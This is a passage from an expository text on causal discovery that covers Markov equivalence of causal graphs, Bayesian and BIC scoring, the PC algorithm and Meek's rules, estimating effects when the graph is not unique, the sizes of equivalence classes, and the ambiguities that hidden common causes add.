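Some scores do not make this assumption, and so prefer some members of a class to others. An early example is K2, which Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits devised for learning graphs from data. K2 treats all possible distributions for each factor as equally likely. A prior that is flat for the factors of X → Y is not flat for the factors of X ← Y, so K2 is not neutral between the two graphs.

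Ayers (2013), in *A Bayesian Method Reexamined*, tested K2 on nine cases in which one variable took each whole number from −4 to 4 and the other was its absolute value. The number determined the absolute value, so the true arrow ran from the number to the absolute value. K2 gave this arrow a probability of 0.34, the reversed arrow 0.62, and the graph with no arrow the rest. Ayers then made larger data sets by copying the nine cases. The probability of the wrong arrow rose to 0.93 with ten copies and 0.9731 with a thousand, but it cannot exceed 0.9735. The extra data helped rule out the graph with no arrow and brought the odds between the two directions closer to a fixed limit, which depends on the prior as well as the nine cases.

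The preference disappears with a different prior. A prior can be thought of as imaginary cases that the investigator adds to the real ones. Ayers spreads the same number of imaginary cases evenly over all combinations of values in every graph, and the two directions then tie at 0.37 each. The BDe score in *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) also treats the two directions equally, but it distributes the imaginary cases according to a single prior guess at the joint distribution, so they need not be spread evenly.

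Chalupka and colleagues work out what flat priors imply for two yes-or-no variables. If the two directions were equally likely beforehand and the table is known exactly, the odds of X → Y against X ← Y are

P(Y=1) P(Y=0) / [P(X=1) P(X=0)].

The formula favours the direction in which the effect is the variable whose probability is closer to one half. If X causes Y, P(Y=1) is a weighted average of P(Y=1 | X=1) and P(Y=1 | X=0). When each of those is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, their average tends to fall near one half. P(X=1) is not such an average, so it is as likely to be near 0 or 1 as near one half.

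In the gene example, Y is active in 50 per cent of cells and Z in 60 per cent, so the odds of Y → Z against Y ← Z are 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96, which slightly favours the arrow from Z to Y. The odds for the direction between X and Y are even, since both are active half the time. With flat priors for every factor, the biologist's initial probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become about 0.598, 0.299 and 0.104. Even perfect knowledge of the table would hardly change these probabilities, and the small change would favour the reversed chain, although the numbers came from the chain.

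Chalupka and colleagues are right that graphs that fit the data equally well need not be equally probable, but the preference for one graph comes from an assumption about which probabilities tend to occur in nature. They estimate that, even when the flat priors are correct, their method gets the direction wrong about 40 per cent of the time for yes-or-no variables and less than 0.1 per cent of the time for variables with ten values each. They also note that under some other priors the same method would be wrong every time. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) finds a similar limit in linear Gaussian models, where the odds between two equivalent graphs converge to a constant that depends only on the priors.

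Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, use priors more ambitiously. They assume that the distribution of the cause carries no information about how the effect depends on the cause. A prior that satisfies this assumption for X → Y may violate it when the same joint distributions are factored according to X ← Y. The two directions can then have different marginal likelihoods, even though either could generate any of the distributions.

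Dhir and colleagues' method made almost no errors on data simulated from its own assumptions. On the Tübingen benchmark of real cause-and-effect pairs, it scored 78.3, slightly above the best rival method's 76.6, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect method scores 100. This is some evidence that the assumption is useful in practice, but it does not refute the non-identifiability argument. Dhir and colleagues say the method's accuracy depends on how well its prior matches reality.

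These priors are unusual because their influence lasts, whereas priors on numbers normally matter less as data accumulate. Suppose two biologists agree that X causes Y and want to estimate P(Y=1 | X=1). One expects 0.5 and the other 0.9, and each gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed cells. After they observe 50 cells with X active, 40 of which also have Y active, their estimates are 0.75 and 0.82. After 1,000 cells with the same proportion, their estimates differ by less than half a percentage point.

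Pearl's 2009 survey, *Causal Inference in Statistics*, notes that sensitivity to prior causal assumptions, such as the assumption that a treatment does not change a patient's gender, remains substantial whatever the sample size. When equivalent graphs are compared, a prior on their parameters works like one of these assumptions. It affects which causal direction is favored, and more observations of the same kind will not correct it.

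### Whether simplicity can break the tie

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, and this helps them choose between classes. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores a graph by the logarithm of its maximum likelihood minus a penalty, which is half the number of free probabilities times the logarithm of the sample size. Higher scores are better. The table below gives the scores for the 100 cells used above, with natural logarithms.

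| Graph | Free probabilities | Log maximum likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 5 | −166.2 | −177.7 |
| X ← Y → Z | 5 | −166.2 | −177.7 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 5 | −166.2 | −177.7 |
| X → Y ← Z | 6 | −173.1 | −186.9 |
| Triangle (the chain plus X → Z) | 7 | −166.2 | −182.3 |

The collider needs one more number than the chain because Y has a separate probability for each of the four combinations of X and Z. It also fits the data worse. The triangle fits exactly as well as the chain, so it scores lower only because of the penalty. Chickering points out that without a penalty, a graph in which every pair of variables is adjacent would always get the highest possible score.

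The three equivalent graphs tie because they have the same maximum likelihood and the same number of free probabilities. Chickering proves that equivalent graphs also tie on the Akaike information criterion, which uses a different penalty, and on two versions of minimum description length, which measures how briefly one can encode the graph and the data together. Squires and Uhler describe a rule that looks for the graph with the fewest arrows among those that fit the distribution. The rule finds the true class if every graph that fits from outside the class has more arrows, but it cannot choose within the class because all the members have the same number.

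One could instead choose the graph with the simplest numbers. The chain and the reversed chain both use 0.8 and 0.2, but the chain also uses 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, while the reversed chain uses 0.6, 0.75 and 0.125. The chain's numbers are shorter in decimal, but the reversed chain looks simpler in binary, where 0.75 and 0.125 end after two and three digits and 0.9 and 0.3 have infinitely many digits. The fork uses the same numbers as the chain.

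Dhir and colleagues raise a similar objection to SLOPPY, a method that compares the two directions by weighing how well each fits against how many parameters it needs. The number of parameters can depend on how one writes the model. SLOPPY also assumes that the noise is small and additive, so it already restricts the conditional distributions.

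## What all graphs in a class agree on

The joint distribution doesn't favour one member of a class over another, but the members can still share many features. With two variables, they share only the adjacency. Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, calls it a fallacy to conclude from this case that probabilities can never tell us about causal structure, because a third variable can make it possible to determine the direction of the arrows. For instance, if X and Z are independent of each other but each depends on Y, both arrows must point into Y.

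This conclusion, like the rest of the section, assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. It also assumes that the investigator knows exactly which independencies hold, although tests on finite samples can give wrong results.

### The completed graph

*A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Acyclic Digraphs* (Andersson, Madigan and Perlman, 1997) represents each class by a single graph, called the essential graph, with the same skeleton as the members. An edge in this graph is an arrow if every member has that same arrow, and a plain line if its direction differs between members. Other authors call the essential graph the completed graph or CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph).

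In the sprinkler diamond, the completed graph has arrows from rain and sprinkler to wet pavement, and undirected lines connecting season to rain and sprinkler. To recover the members of the class, one directs each line without creating a cycle or a new v-structure, which gives the three graphs found earlier.

By Verma and Pearl's theorem, the arrows in a v-structure are the same in every graph in the class. Other arrows can be fixed too, as Andersson and colleagues show with a graph that fits the garden example if we add one arrow. Suppose the season also affects the pavement directly, because one season has more dew. The arrows from rain and sprinkler to the pavement still form a v-structure, which leaves eight ways to direct the three arrows at the season. Three of these create a cycle and two create a new v-structure, rain → season ← sprinkler, so all five are ruled out. In the other three,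 the season points to the pavement, although that arrow is not part of any v-structure.

Checking every combination is easy with eight, but the number doubles with each arrow outside the v-structures. Larger graphs need a quicker method.

### The PC algorithm

Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour developed such a method, called the PC algorithm after Peter and Clark. It recovers the class from a set of independencies by finding the skeleton, then the v-structures, then any other fixed arrows.

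For example, suppose a garden is described by five yes-or-no variables. Low air pressure (E) makes rain (A) more likely. Rain and a sprinkler (B), now on a random timer, each make the pavement wet (C), and a wet pavement is more likely to be slippery (D). The true graph has the arrows E → A, A → C, B → C and C → D, but the investigator knows only the independencies.

Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) describe the first step in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables, ten in this example. It deletes the line between any two variables that are unconditionally independent, then between any two that are independent given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Whenever it deletes a line, it records the set of variables that separated the pair.

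| Pair | Separating set |
|---|---|
| rain (A), sprinkler (B) | empty |
| air pressure (E), sprinkler (B) | empty |
| air pressure (E), wet (C) | {A} |
| air pressure (E), slippery (D) | {A} |
| rain (A), slippery (D) | {C} |
| sprinkler (B), slippery (D) | {C} |

The lines E – A, A – C, B – C and C – D remain, and they form the true skeleton.

For each pair of variables, the algorithm only needs to try conditioning sets of variables that are still adjacent to one of the two. This is enough because, of any two variables, at least one has no effect on the other. If the two are not adjacent, the parents of that variable separate them, and the algorithm never deletes the line between a variable and its parent. In the garden, it needs at most 36 of the 80 possible tests: ten with nothing conditioned on, up to 23 given one variable and up to three given two.

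Larger graphs can require many more conditional independence tests. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, explain that the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours of the best-connected variable. They present an algorithm that often needs far fewer, but they also prove that if the completed graph contains s variables with a line between every two of them, any constraint-based method needs at least 2^s − s − 1 tests. For ten such variables, that is 1,013 tests.

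The second step is to find the v-structures. The garden's skeleton has four triples in which a variable lies between two others that are not adjacent to each other: E – A – C, A – C – B, A – C – D and B – C – D. As shown earlier, the middle variable is a collider exactly when it is missing from the set that separates the outer two. This is true only of A – C – B, where the separating set is empty, so the algorithm draws A → C ← B.

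### Meek's rules

Verma and Pearl observed that some of the remaining lines can point only one way, because the other direction would create a new v-structure or a cycle. Meek (2013), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, turned this observation into rules, which the algorithm applies until none of them fits any longer:

- Rule 1: if X → Y and Y – Z, and X and Z are not adjacent, then Y → Z. The opposite direction would create the v-structure X → Y ← Z.
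- Rule 2: if X → Y → Z and X – Z, then X → Z. The opposite direction would complete the cycle X → Y → Z → X.
- Rule 3: if Y → W ← Z, where Y and Z are not adjacent, and lines join X to each of Y, Z and W, then X → W. With the opposite direction, W → X, the only way to avoid a cycle would be to add Y → X and Z → X, and these two arrows would form a new v-structure at X.

In the garden, rule 1 applies to A → C and C – D. Rain and slipperiness are not adjacent, so if the last arrow pointed from D to C, it would form a v-structure with A → C. The algorithm therefore draws C → D. No rule applies to the line between E and A, and the completed graph is:

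E – A → C ← B, with C → D

The class has two members, the true graph and the one with E ← A. An investigator could infer from the independencies alone that a wet pavement causes slipperiness, but not whether low pressure brings rain or rain lowers the pressure.

Rule 2 would apply if rain also made the pavement slippery directly, for example by washing leaves onto it. Rain and slipperiness would then be adjacent, so rule 1 would no longer apply to A → C, but it would still apply to B → C and give C → D. Rule 2 would then turn the line A – D into A → D, because A → C → D already runs in that direction. Rule 3 applies to the garden example with dew, where the season has lines to rain, sprinkler and pavement, and the arrow has to run from season to pavement.

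Meek proves that the three rules find every arrow that the members share. Once no rule applies, any variable with an arrow into one end of a line also has an arrow into the other end. Directing the line therefore cannot create a v-structure with an existing arrow, and Meek shows that it cannot create a cycle with one either. The remaining lines form separate pieces in which every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut, a line between two variables that are not neighbors on the loop. In such a piece, one can choose any line, point it either way, and then direct the other lines without creating a cycle or a v-structure. So each of these lines points one way in some members and the other way in others. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) notes that Meek's fourth rule matters only when the investigator adds background knowledge.

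Andersson and colleagues start from the completed graph and prove that every arrow in it either belongs to a v-structure or fits the pattern of rule 1, 2 or 3. To see why a particular arrow is fixed, a reader therefore needs to look at no more than two variables besides its endpoints.

### A class with no fixed arrows

For the three genes, by contrast, the PC algorithm draws no arrows in the second step because Y is not a collider. All three of Meek's rules need at least one arrow to start from, so they add none, and the completed graph is X – Y – Z.

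Andersson and colleagues prove that the completed graph for a class consists entirely of undirected edges exactly when the graphs in that class have no v-structures.

Measuring another gene might help the biologist, but measuring more cells would not. Suppose the true graph is the chain X → Y → Z, and a fourth gene W, independent of X, also causes Y. The v-structure X → Y ← W then fixes two arrows, and rule 1 gives Y → Z, so the whole graph is known. In Scheines's example of this pattern, three independencies (X and W; X and Z given Y; W and Z given Y) are enough to establish that Y causes Z. But if the true graph were the fork with W → Y added, there would be no v-structure, and all three edges would stay undirected.

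### Effects when the graph is not unique

An investigator often wants to know the size of one effect and has no need for the whole graph. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, propose calculating the effect in every member of the class and reporting all the results. In any one member, the result of an intervention on X is

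P(y | do(X=x)) = the sum over w of P(y | x, w) P(w),

where w runs over the possible values of X's parents. If Y is itself one of those parents, the intervention does not change its probability. The members differ only in which variables count as parents, because the probabilities on the right-hand side all come from the same joint distribution.

For yes-or-no variables, the effect of Y on Z can be defined as the difference between P(Z=1) after do(Y=1) and after do(Y=0). In the gene example, the possible effects are:

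| Effect | X → Y → Z | X ← Y → Z | X ← Y ← Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| of X on Y | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| of Y on X | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| of Y on Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| of Z on Y | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| of X on Z | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| of Z on X | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

The effect of Y on Z is 0.6, 0.6 or 0. Every row contains a zero, so the biologist can't be sure that any particular gene affects another. Maathuis and colleagues point out that the full table holds more information than the rows taken separately, because it also shows which effects belong to the same graph. Each column has a 0.6 for the effect of Y on X, on Z or on both. Switching Y on must therefore change at least one of the other genes, though the biologist can't tell which.

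The effect of Y on Z is 0.6 in two of the three graphs, so the probability that it is 0.6 would be two thirds if the graphs were equally probable. For the biologist who gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that probability is 0.9.

A set of possible effects can be informative even when its values differ. If none of the values is zero, the effect is real. If all are positive, the effect is positive and the smallest value is a lower bound on its size. In the original sprinkler diamond, suppose the pavement is wet on 90 per cent of days with both rain and the sprinkler, 80 per cent with rain alone, 70 per cent with the sprinkler alone and 10 per cent with neither, and the other figures are as before. In the two graphs with season → rain, making it rain raises the chance of a wet pavement by 45 percentage points. In the third graph, rain → season → sprinkler, the increase is 36 points,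 because rain would also change the season and make the sprinkler less likely to be on. An investigator who knew nothing about gardens could still conclude that making it rain raises the chance of a wet pavement by at least 36 points.

Maathuis and colleagues say that listing every member of the class becomes impractical beyond about ten variables. Only the parents of the cause matter to the calculation, so they list its possible sets of parents instead. In one of their examples, lines join four variables in a row, X3 – X2 – X1 – X4, and the question is how X1 affects an outcome. Four of the eight ways to direct the lines are in the class. X1 has no parents in one member, X2 as its parent in two, and X4 in one. Maathuis and colleagues reject only sets of parents that would create a new v-structure at X1. They therefore reject {X2, X4} and calculate the effect for the other three sets. They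 prove that this method always finds every distinct value, although it doesn't show how many members give each one.

They developed the method to find genes that affect vitamin B2 production in a bacterium, using observational data on nearly its whole genome. It ranks the genes by the lower bound on their effects, so that biologists can test the most promising ones first. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extended it to interventions on several variables at once.

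Both papers work with linear models, in which one can find an effect by regressing the outcome on the cause and the cause's parents. Regressing on every variable would estimate a different quantity. In one model that Maathuis and colleagues describe, the variable with the largest coefficient in the full regression, 2, has the smallest causal effect, 0.4. Its direct effect is 2, but two indirect routes contribute −0.8 each, and the full regression leaves them out because it holds the variables along them constant.

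### When all members give the same effect

A path in the completed graph may lead from X to Y without going against an arrow. *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs* (Perković, 2019) proves that all members of the class agree on the effect of X on Y, whatever the joint distribution, if and only if no such path begins with a line. *A Complete Generalized Adjustment Criterion* (2015) explains that this is because a path that begins with a line can carry an effect in some members but not in others.

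This condition explains why the diamond has two figures. The path rain → wet begins with an arrow, but rain – season – sprinkler → wet begins with a line and never goes against an arrow. So the graphs in the class can give different total effects of rain on the pavement, even though they all contain the arrow rain → wet.

In the five-variable garden, the effect of a wet pavement (C) on slipperiness (D) is the same in both members of the class. The only path between them is C → D, so if the pavement is slippery on 80 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry days, wetting it raises the chance of slipperiness by 70 percentage points. *Practically Effective Adjustment Variable Selection in Causal Inference* (2025) gives a simpler test that also covers this case. If a variable has no lines attached to it, the class determines all its effects.

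That test is sufficient but not necessary. Rain (A) has a line to air pressure, but its effect on slipperiness is the same in both members because the only path from rain to slipperiness is A → C → D. Perković shows that when an effect is the same in every member, one can calculate it by adjusting only for the cause's parents in the completed graph, unless the outcome is one of those parents, in which case the effect is zero. Rain has no parents there, so its effect is the difference in how often the pavement is slippery on rainy days and on other days. If the pavement is wet on 90 per cent of rainy days and 40 per cent of other days, it is slippery on 73 per cent of rainy days and 38 per cent of other days, and the effect is 35 percentage points.

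With five variables, there are 20 questions of the form "what is the effect of this variable on that one?" The completed graph is enough to answer 16 of them. Eleven of these effects are zero, and the five nonzero ones are the effects of rain and sprinkler on wetness and slipperiness, and of wetness on slipperiness. The four open questions are the effects of air pressure on rain, wetness and slipperiness, and of rain on air pressure. For the three genes, all six questions are open.

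In *Knowledge-Informed Local Causal Discovery of Optimal Adjustment Sets*, Ahn, Leite and colleagues (2026) applied a method that uses only observational data to a well-known set of protein measurements. The method did not find a valid set of variables to adjust for in any of the cases they tested. They attribute such failures to unreliable independence tests and to the many edges left undirected in the learned graph.

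## How many graphs remain, and what hidden causes add

The number of DAGs in a class is the simplest measure of how much the independencies leave undetermined. In *Counting and Exploring Sizes of Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs*, He, Jia and Yu (2015) point out that this number matters for estimating effects and for learning the true graph through further experiments.

### Classes that one can count by hand

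A class has n members if it has no v-structures and lines join its n variables into a tree, so that exactly one path connects any two of them. In each member, one variable has no parents and every arrow points away from it, and any of the n variables can be that one. For the three genes, that variable is X in the chain, Y in the fork and Z in the reversed chain.

If every pair of variables is adjacent, each ordering of the variables gives a different DAG, and all of these DAGs are equivalent. With n variables, the class has n! members, which is 6 for three variables and 3,628,800 for ten.

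If the completed graph consists of m separate lines, each can point either way independently of the others, so the class has 2^m members, or more than a million when m is 20.

Most classes combine such cases. To find the size of any class, one deletes the arrows from its completed graph, counts the ways to direct each connected piece that remains, and multiplies the results, as *Counting and Sampling from Markov Equivalent DAGs Using Clique Trees* (2018) explains. In the sprinkler diamond, the only piece is the tree rain – season – sprinkler, which gives three members. In the five-variable garden, the only piece is the line between air pressure and rain, which gives two.

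### Averages over all graphs

Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, used a computer to count every class for up to ten variables. With three variables, one can check their result by hand:

| Lines in the skeleton | Possible skeletons | DAGs | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | one with 1 member |
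| 1 | 3 | 6 | three with 2 members |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | three with 3 members, three with 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | one with 6 members |

Three variables have 25 DAGs in 11 classes, or about 2.3 per class. Four variables have 543 DAGs in 185 classes, or 2.9 per class. Ten variables have more than 10^18 classes, but the average size is only 3.73. The ratio of classes to DAGs seems to level off at about 0.267, which would keep the average near 3.75 as more variables are added. More than a quarter of the ten-variable classes have a single member, and 99 per cent have 24 or fewer.

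In *Approximate Counting of Graphical Models Via MCMC Revisited*, Sonntag, Peña and Gómez-Olmedo used random sampling to estimate the ratio of equivalence classes to graphs for up to 31 variables. They also found that the average class is small and that most classes are close to the average size.

An average over classes weights large and small classes equally, although the true graph is more likely to be in a large one. If the true graph is equally likely to be any of the 25 DAGs on three variables, the expected size of its class is 3.16, and the chance that it is the only graph in its class is 4 in 25.

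Schmid and Sly (2022) prove in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the expected size of a random DAG's class stays below some fixed number however many variables there are. Very large classes are rare, because the chance that a random DAG's class has more than t members falls faster than any inverse power of t. The share of DAGs that are alone in their class tends to a positive limit, estimated from simulations at about 7 per cent.

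### Why sparse graphs are different

These results suggest that observational data nearly determine the graph, but they give every DAG the same weight, and most DAGs have many arrows. In Gillispie and Perlman's count for ten variables, about 25 of the 45 pairs of variables are joined in a typical class. Their formula puts the typical number of arrows at about n²/4 for n variables, so a typical graph on 1,000 variables would join each variable to about 500 others. Few causal systems are likely to be so densely connected.

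Random graphs this dense have small classes because few of their arrows are covered. For A → B to be covered, A and B must share all their other parents. Suppose ten other variables come before A and B in the causal order, and each has an independent 50% chance of being a parent of A and the same chance of being a parent of B. The chance that A and B have the same parents among these ten is 1 in 1,024. The complete graph is an exception, since every arrow between consecutive variables in its causal order is covered.

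*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) studies sparser graphs. They include each possible arrow between n variables with probability p, and start again if the graph contains a cycle. Setting p to one half makes all DAGs equally likely, and a smaller p favours graphs with fewer arrows. They prove that when p is at least 6/n but well below 1/log n, the graph's equivalence class almost certainly has at least 2^k members, where k grows in proportion to (1/p) / log²(1/p). If the average number of neighbours stays constant as variables are added, k grows like n / log² n, so the class grows almost exponentially.

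The proof relies on covered arrows near the top of the graph. Suppose a variable has only one parent, and that parent has no parents of its own. The arrow between them is covered, because neither variable has any other parent. Reversing it changes the parents of only those two variables. So if k covered arrows have no variables in common, any combination of them can be reversed, which gives 2^k equivalent graphs. Jahn and colleagues show that a large sparse graph almost always contains many such arrows.

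The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and its constants are too small to help with ordinary data sets. With p = 6/n, the formula in the proof does not guarantee even one such arrow until n exceeds two million. Jahn and colleagues call for numerical studies of smaller graphs.

He, Jia and Yu (2012), in *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs*, sampled sparse classes with up to about a thousand variables. In most of them, the completed graph had more arrows than lines, and the lines formed small separate pieces. The number of pieces grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Each piece at least doubles the size of the class, so class sizes grew exponentially with the number of variables in these samples too.

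The same findings show that the size of a class can overstate how much is unknown. Suppose a graph has 1,500 arrows, and its completed graph leaves 50 of them as separate lines. The class has 2^50 members, more than a thousand million million, but the directions of about 97 per cent of the arrows are known.

### Hidden common causes

All these counts assume that there are no hidden common causes. Dropping this assumption enlarges the classes, including those that had only one member.

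Suppose genes X and Z are each active in half of all cells, independently of each other. Gene Y is active in 90 per cent of cells where both are active, 50 per cent where one is, and 10 per cent where neither is. Among DAGs without hidden variables, only X → Y ← Z matches these independencies. But the joint distribution of X, Y and Z would be exactly the same if X copied an unmeasured gene L, Z copied another unmeasured gene M, and Y responded to L and M rather than to X and Z.

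If we draw a double-headed arrow for each hidden common cause, this second graph is X ↔ Y ↔ Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several other graphs also join the class, including X → Y ↔ Z. These graphs imply different results for interventions. Y is active in 70 per cent of the cells where X is active. If the biologist switches X on in every cell, Y will be active in 70 per cent of cells under X → Y ← Z, but will stay at its usual 50 per cent under X ↔ Y ↔ Z.

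A v-structure X → Y ← Z therefore no longer shows that X causes Y. Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012) explain in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* that it still shows that Y causes neither X nor Z. If Y caused X, whatever makes Z and Y dependent would also make Z and X dependent, but X and Z are independent.

Hidden causes also add alternatives such as X ↔ Y → Z for the original three genes, where X and Z are independent given Y. But the biologist can still conclude that Y causes at least one of the others. X and Z are dependent without conditioning, so a path without colliders connects them. Conditioning on Y blocks that path, so Y must lie on it, with at least one arrow pointing away from Y. Since the path has no colliders, the arrows continue in that direction until they reach X or Z.

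### An effect that survives hidden causes

With four variables, the independencies can establish that one particular variable causes another, even when hidden causes are allowed. Mani and colleagues study the graph A → X ← B with X → Y, which they call a Y structure because of its shape. The garden example has this structure, since rain and the sprinkler make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is more likely to be slippery.

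Rain and sprinkler are independent, so wetness is a collider between them and causes neither. If an unmeasured variable influenced both wetness and slipperiness, wetness would also be a collider on the path rain → wet ↔ slippery, and conditioning on it would make rain and slipperiness dependent. The same would happen if slipperiness caused wetness. Both results would hold even if rain and wetness shared a hidden common cause instead of rain causing wetness. But rain and slipperiness are independent given wetness, so wetness must cause slipperiness, and none of their correlation can come from a hidden common cause.

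The earlier estimate that wetting the pavement raises the chance of slipperiness by 70 percentage points therefore stands, but the estimates for rain and the sprinkler do not, because hidden common causes could explain their correlations with wetness. Assuming no hidden causes, the completed graph determined 16 of the 20 effects in the five-variable garden. Dropping that assumption leaves 12. The eleven effects that were zero are still zero, and of the other five, only the effect of wetness on slipperiness can still be determined.

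This argument assumes that the sample does not over-represent some kinds of days. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves that an extended version of the pattern supports the same conclusion under such selection, even if the variables influence each other in loops.

Independencies can also reveal that a hidden common cause exists. Zhang and Spirtes, in *A Transformational Characterization of Markov Equivalence for Directed Maximal Ancestral Graphs*, give a set of independencies among five variables that no DAG can produce without hidden variables. Four variables are enough for a simpler case. Imagine two lamps, each with its own switch, and suppose that the lamps are correlated but each is independent of the other's switch:

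left switch → left lamp ↔ right lamp ← right switch

The left lamp is a collider between the left switch and the right lamp, so it does not cause the right lamp. By the same reasoning, the right lamp does not cause the left one. Unless selection produces the correlation between the lamps, they must share a hidden cause.

### Direct effects and loops

Without hidden causes, equivalent graphs always have the same skeleton, so the investigator at least knows which variables are adjacent. But if there are hidden causes, the investigator may not be able to tell which variables are adjacent.

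Suppose rain makes the pavement wet and wet pavement is more likely to be slippery, but unrecorded frost also makes the pavement both wet and slippery. Rain and slipperiness are dependent through wetness. Conditioning on wetness blocks that route but opens the one through frost (rain → wet ↔ slippery), so they remain dependent. Adding an arrow from rain to slipperiness would not change any of the independencies, so they can't show whether rain also affects slipperiness directly. Jahn and colleagues prove that adding the arrow leaves the independencies unchanged wherever the three variables appear in a larger graph.

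Each such optional arrow doubles the number of equivalent graphs, provided no two of the groups of three variables share more than one variable. Jahn and colleagues apply this to random graphs in which each pair of variables has a hidden common cause with probability one half. The expected size of the class is at least 2 to a power that grows in proportion to n². These graphs are even less realistic than uniformly random DAGs, because so many pairs share a hidden cause. The result shows how bad the ambiguity can be, but a system with only a few hidden causes might have much less.

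One response is to use graphs that record less. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that in a maximal ancestral graph, an arrow from A to B means that A causes B directly or indirectly. An arrowhead at A means that A does not cause the variable at the other end. Two variables are adjacent whenever no set of measured variables separates them, so the graph includes the arrow from rain to slipperiness whether or not there is a direct effect. Equivalent graphs of this kind have the same skeleton and v-structures, but Zhang and Spirtes note that these two conditions are no longer sufficient for equivalence. On certain longer paths, the graphs must also share any colliders whose neighbours are adjacent to each other.

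Zhang and Spirtes also extend Chickering's result about reversing one arrow at a time. They prove that one can turn any such graph into any equivalent one by adding or removing one arrowhead at a time, with every intermediate graph in the same class. Jahn and colleagues suggest that classes of maximal ancestral graphs may be smaller, but they also show that a single such graph can stand for an enormous number of graphs with different direct effects.

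Feedback creates a different ambiguity. Suppose three genes regulate each other in a loop, X → Y → Z → X, and a fourth gene, W, acts on Y. If the loop runs the other way, X → Z → Y → X, and W acts on X instead, the independencies are the same. In general, reversing any loop of three or more variables preserves the independencies if each arrow entering the loop from outside moves to the variable that came before its target in the original loop.

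Jahn and colleagues use these reversals to find a lower bound on the expected size of the equivalence class for random graphs that may contain loops. They divide the n variables into groups of three, about a quarter of which form a loop. Each loop can run either way, so the bound is roughly 2^(n/12), or about a thousand graphs for 120 variables. The link between these graphs and independencies is firmly established only for linear models.

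### Constraints beyond independence

If there are no hidden causes and the factors are unrestricted, the joint distribution gives no information about the graph beyond the independencies. With hidden causes, a graph can also restrict the distribution in other ways, so graphs that imply the same independencies may generate different sets of distributions, and we can sometimes use data to tell them apart.

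Some of these restrictions are equations. Take the chain A → B → C → D, with a hidden common cause of B and D. No set of measured variables separates A from D, so there is no independence between them to test. But the sum over b of

P(b | a) P(d | a, b, c)

must be the same for every value of a. The sum equals the probability of d after an intervention that sets C to c, and A can affect D only through C.

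Other restrictions are inequalities, and one of them bears on whether rain affects slipperiness directly. Suppose it does not, and that rain is independent of the frost and of everything else that affects the pavement. On any given day, a wet pavement would then be equally slippery whether or not it had rained. No day could be one on which the pavement would be wet and slippery with rain, but wet and not slippery without it. These are therefore two separate kinds of day, and their shares cannot add up to more than one:

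P(wet, slippery | rain) + P(wet, not slippery | no rain) ≤ 1

If the pavement is wet and slippery on 80 per cent of rainy days, and wet but not slippery on 30 per cent of days without rain, the sum is 1.1, so rain must have some other connection with slipperiness, such as a direct effect. If the second figure is 10 per cent, the sum is 0.9, which is compatible with both graphs. Judea Pearl discovered this inequality, and statisticians can use it to check whether randomly assigning a treatment affects patients only by changing what they take.

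Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025), in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*, measure how much information is missing from independencies. They group graphs with hidden causes by the distributions those graphs can generate. They assume the order of the variables is known, so later ones cannot cause earlier ones. Under that assumption, every DAG without hidden causes would be alone in its class, so all the ambiguity they find comes from hidden causes.

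Three variables give 72 graphs in 15 classes, and independencies alone single out ten of those classes. Four variables give 7,296 graphs in at least 1,253 classes, and independencies alone single out only 114, fewer than one in ten.

At least 85 per cent of the 1,253 four-variable classes imply inequalities. A class implies none only if its graphs can generate the same distributions as some DAG without hidden causes, possibly with the variables in a different order. Gillispie and Perlman counted 185 classes of such DAGs, which is less than 15 per cent of the total.

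When Ansanelli and colleagues also compared which combinations of values each graph allows, they could single out 1,156 classes. This shows that the graphs differ in principle, but the difference may not show up in real data. A distribution that satisfies an inequality is often compatible with graphs that don't imply it, as in the garden when the sum is 0.9. Many of the differences also depend on certain combinations never occurring, which no finite sample can establish.

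The graph for the two lamps belongs to one of the 114 classes that independencies do single out, but it also implies an inequality, named after the physicist John Bell. Suppose someone sets the switches at random and wants the lamps to match unless both switches are on, in which case they should differ. A hidden common cause can fix each lamp's response to its own switch in advance, but no set of responses succeeds for more than three of the four switch settings. The success rate therefore cannot exceed 75 per cent. Measurements on pairs of quantum particles can reach about 85 per cent, while each result remains independent of the distant setting. Ansanelli and colleagues explain that no graph with ordinary hidden variables can account for such data without violating faithfulness.

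## The Markov and faithfulness assumptions

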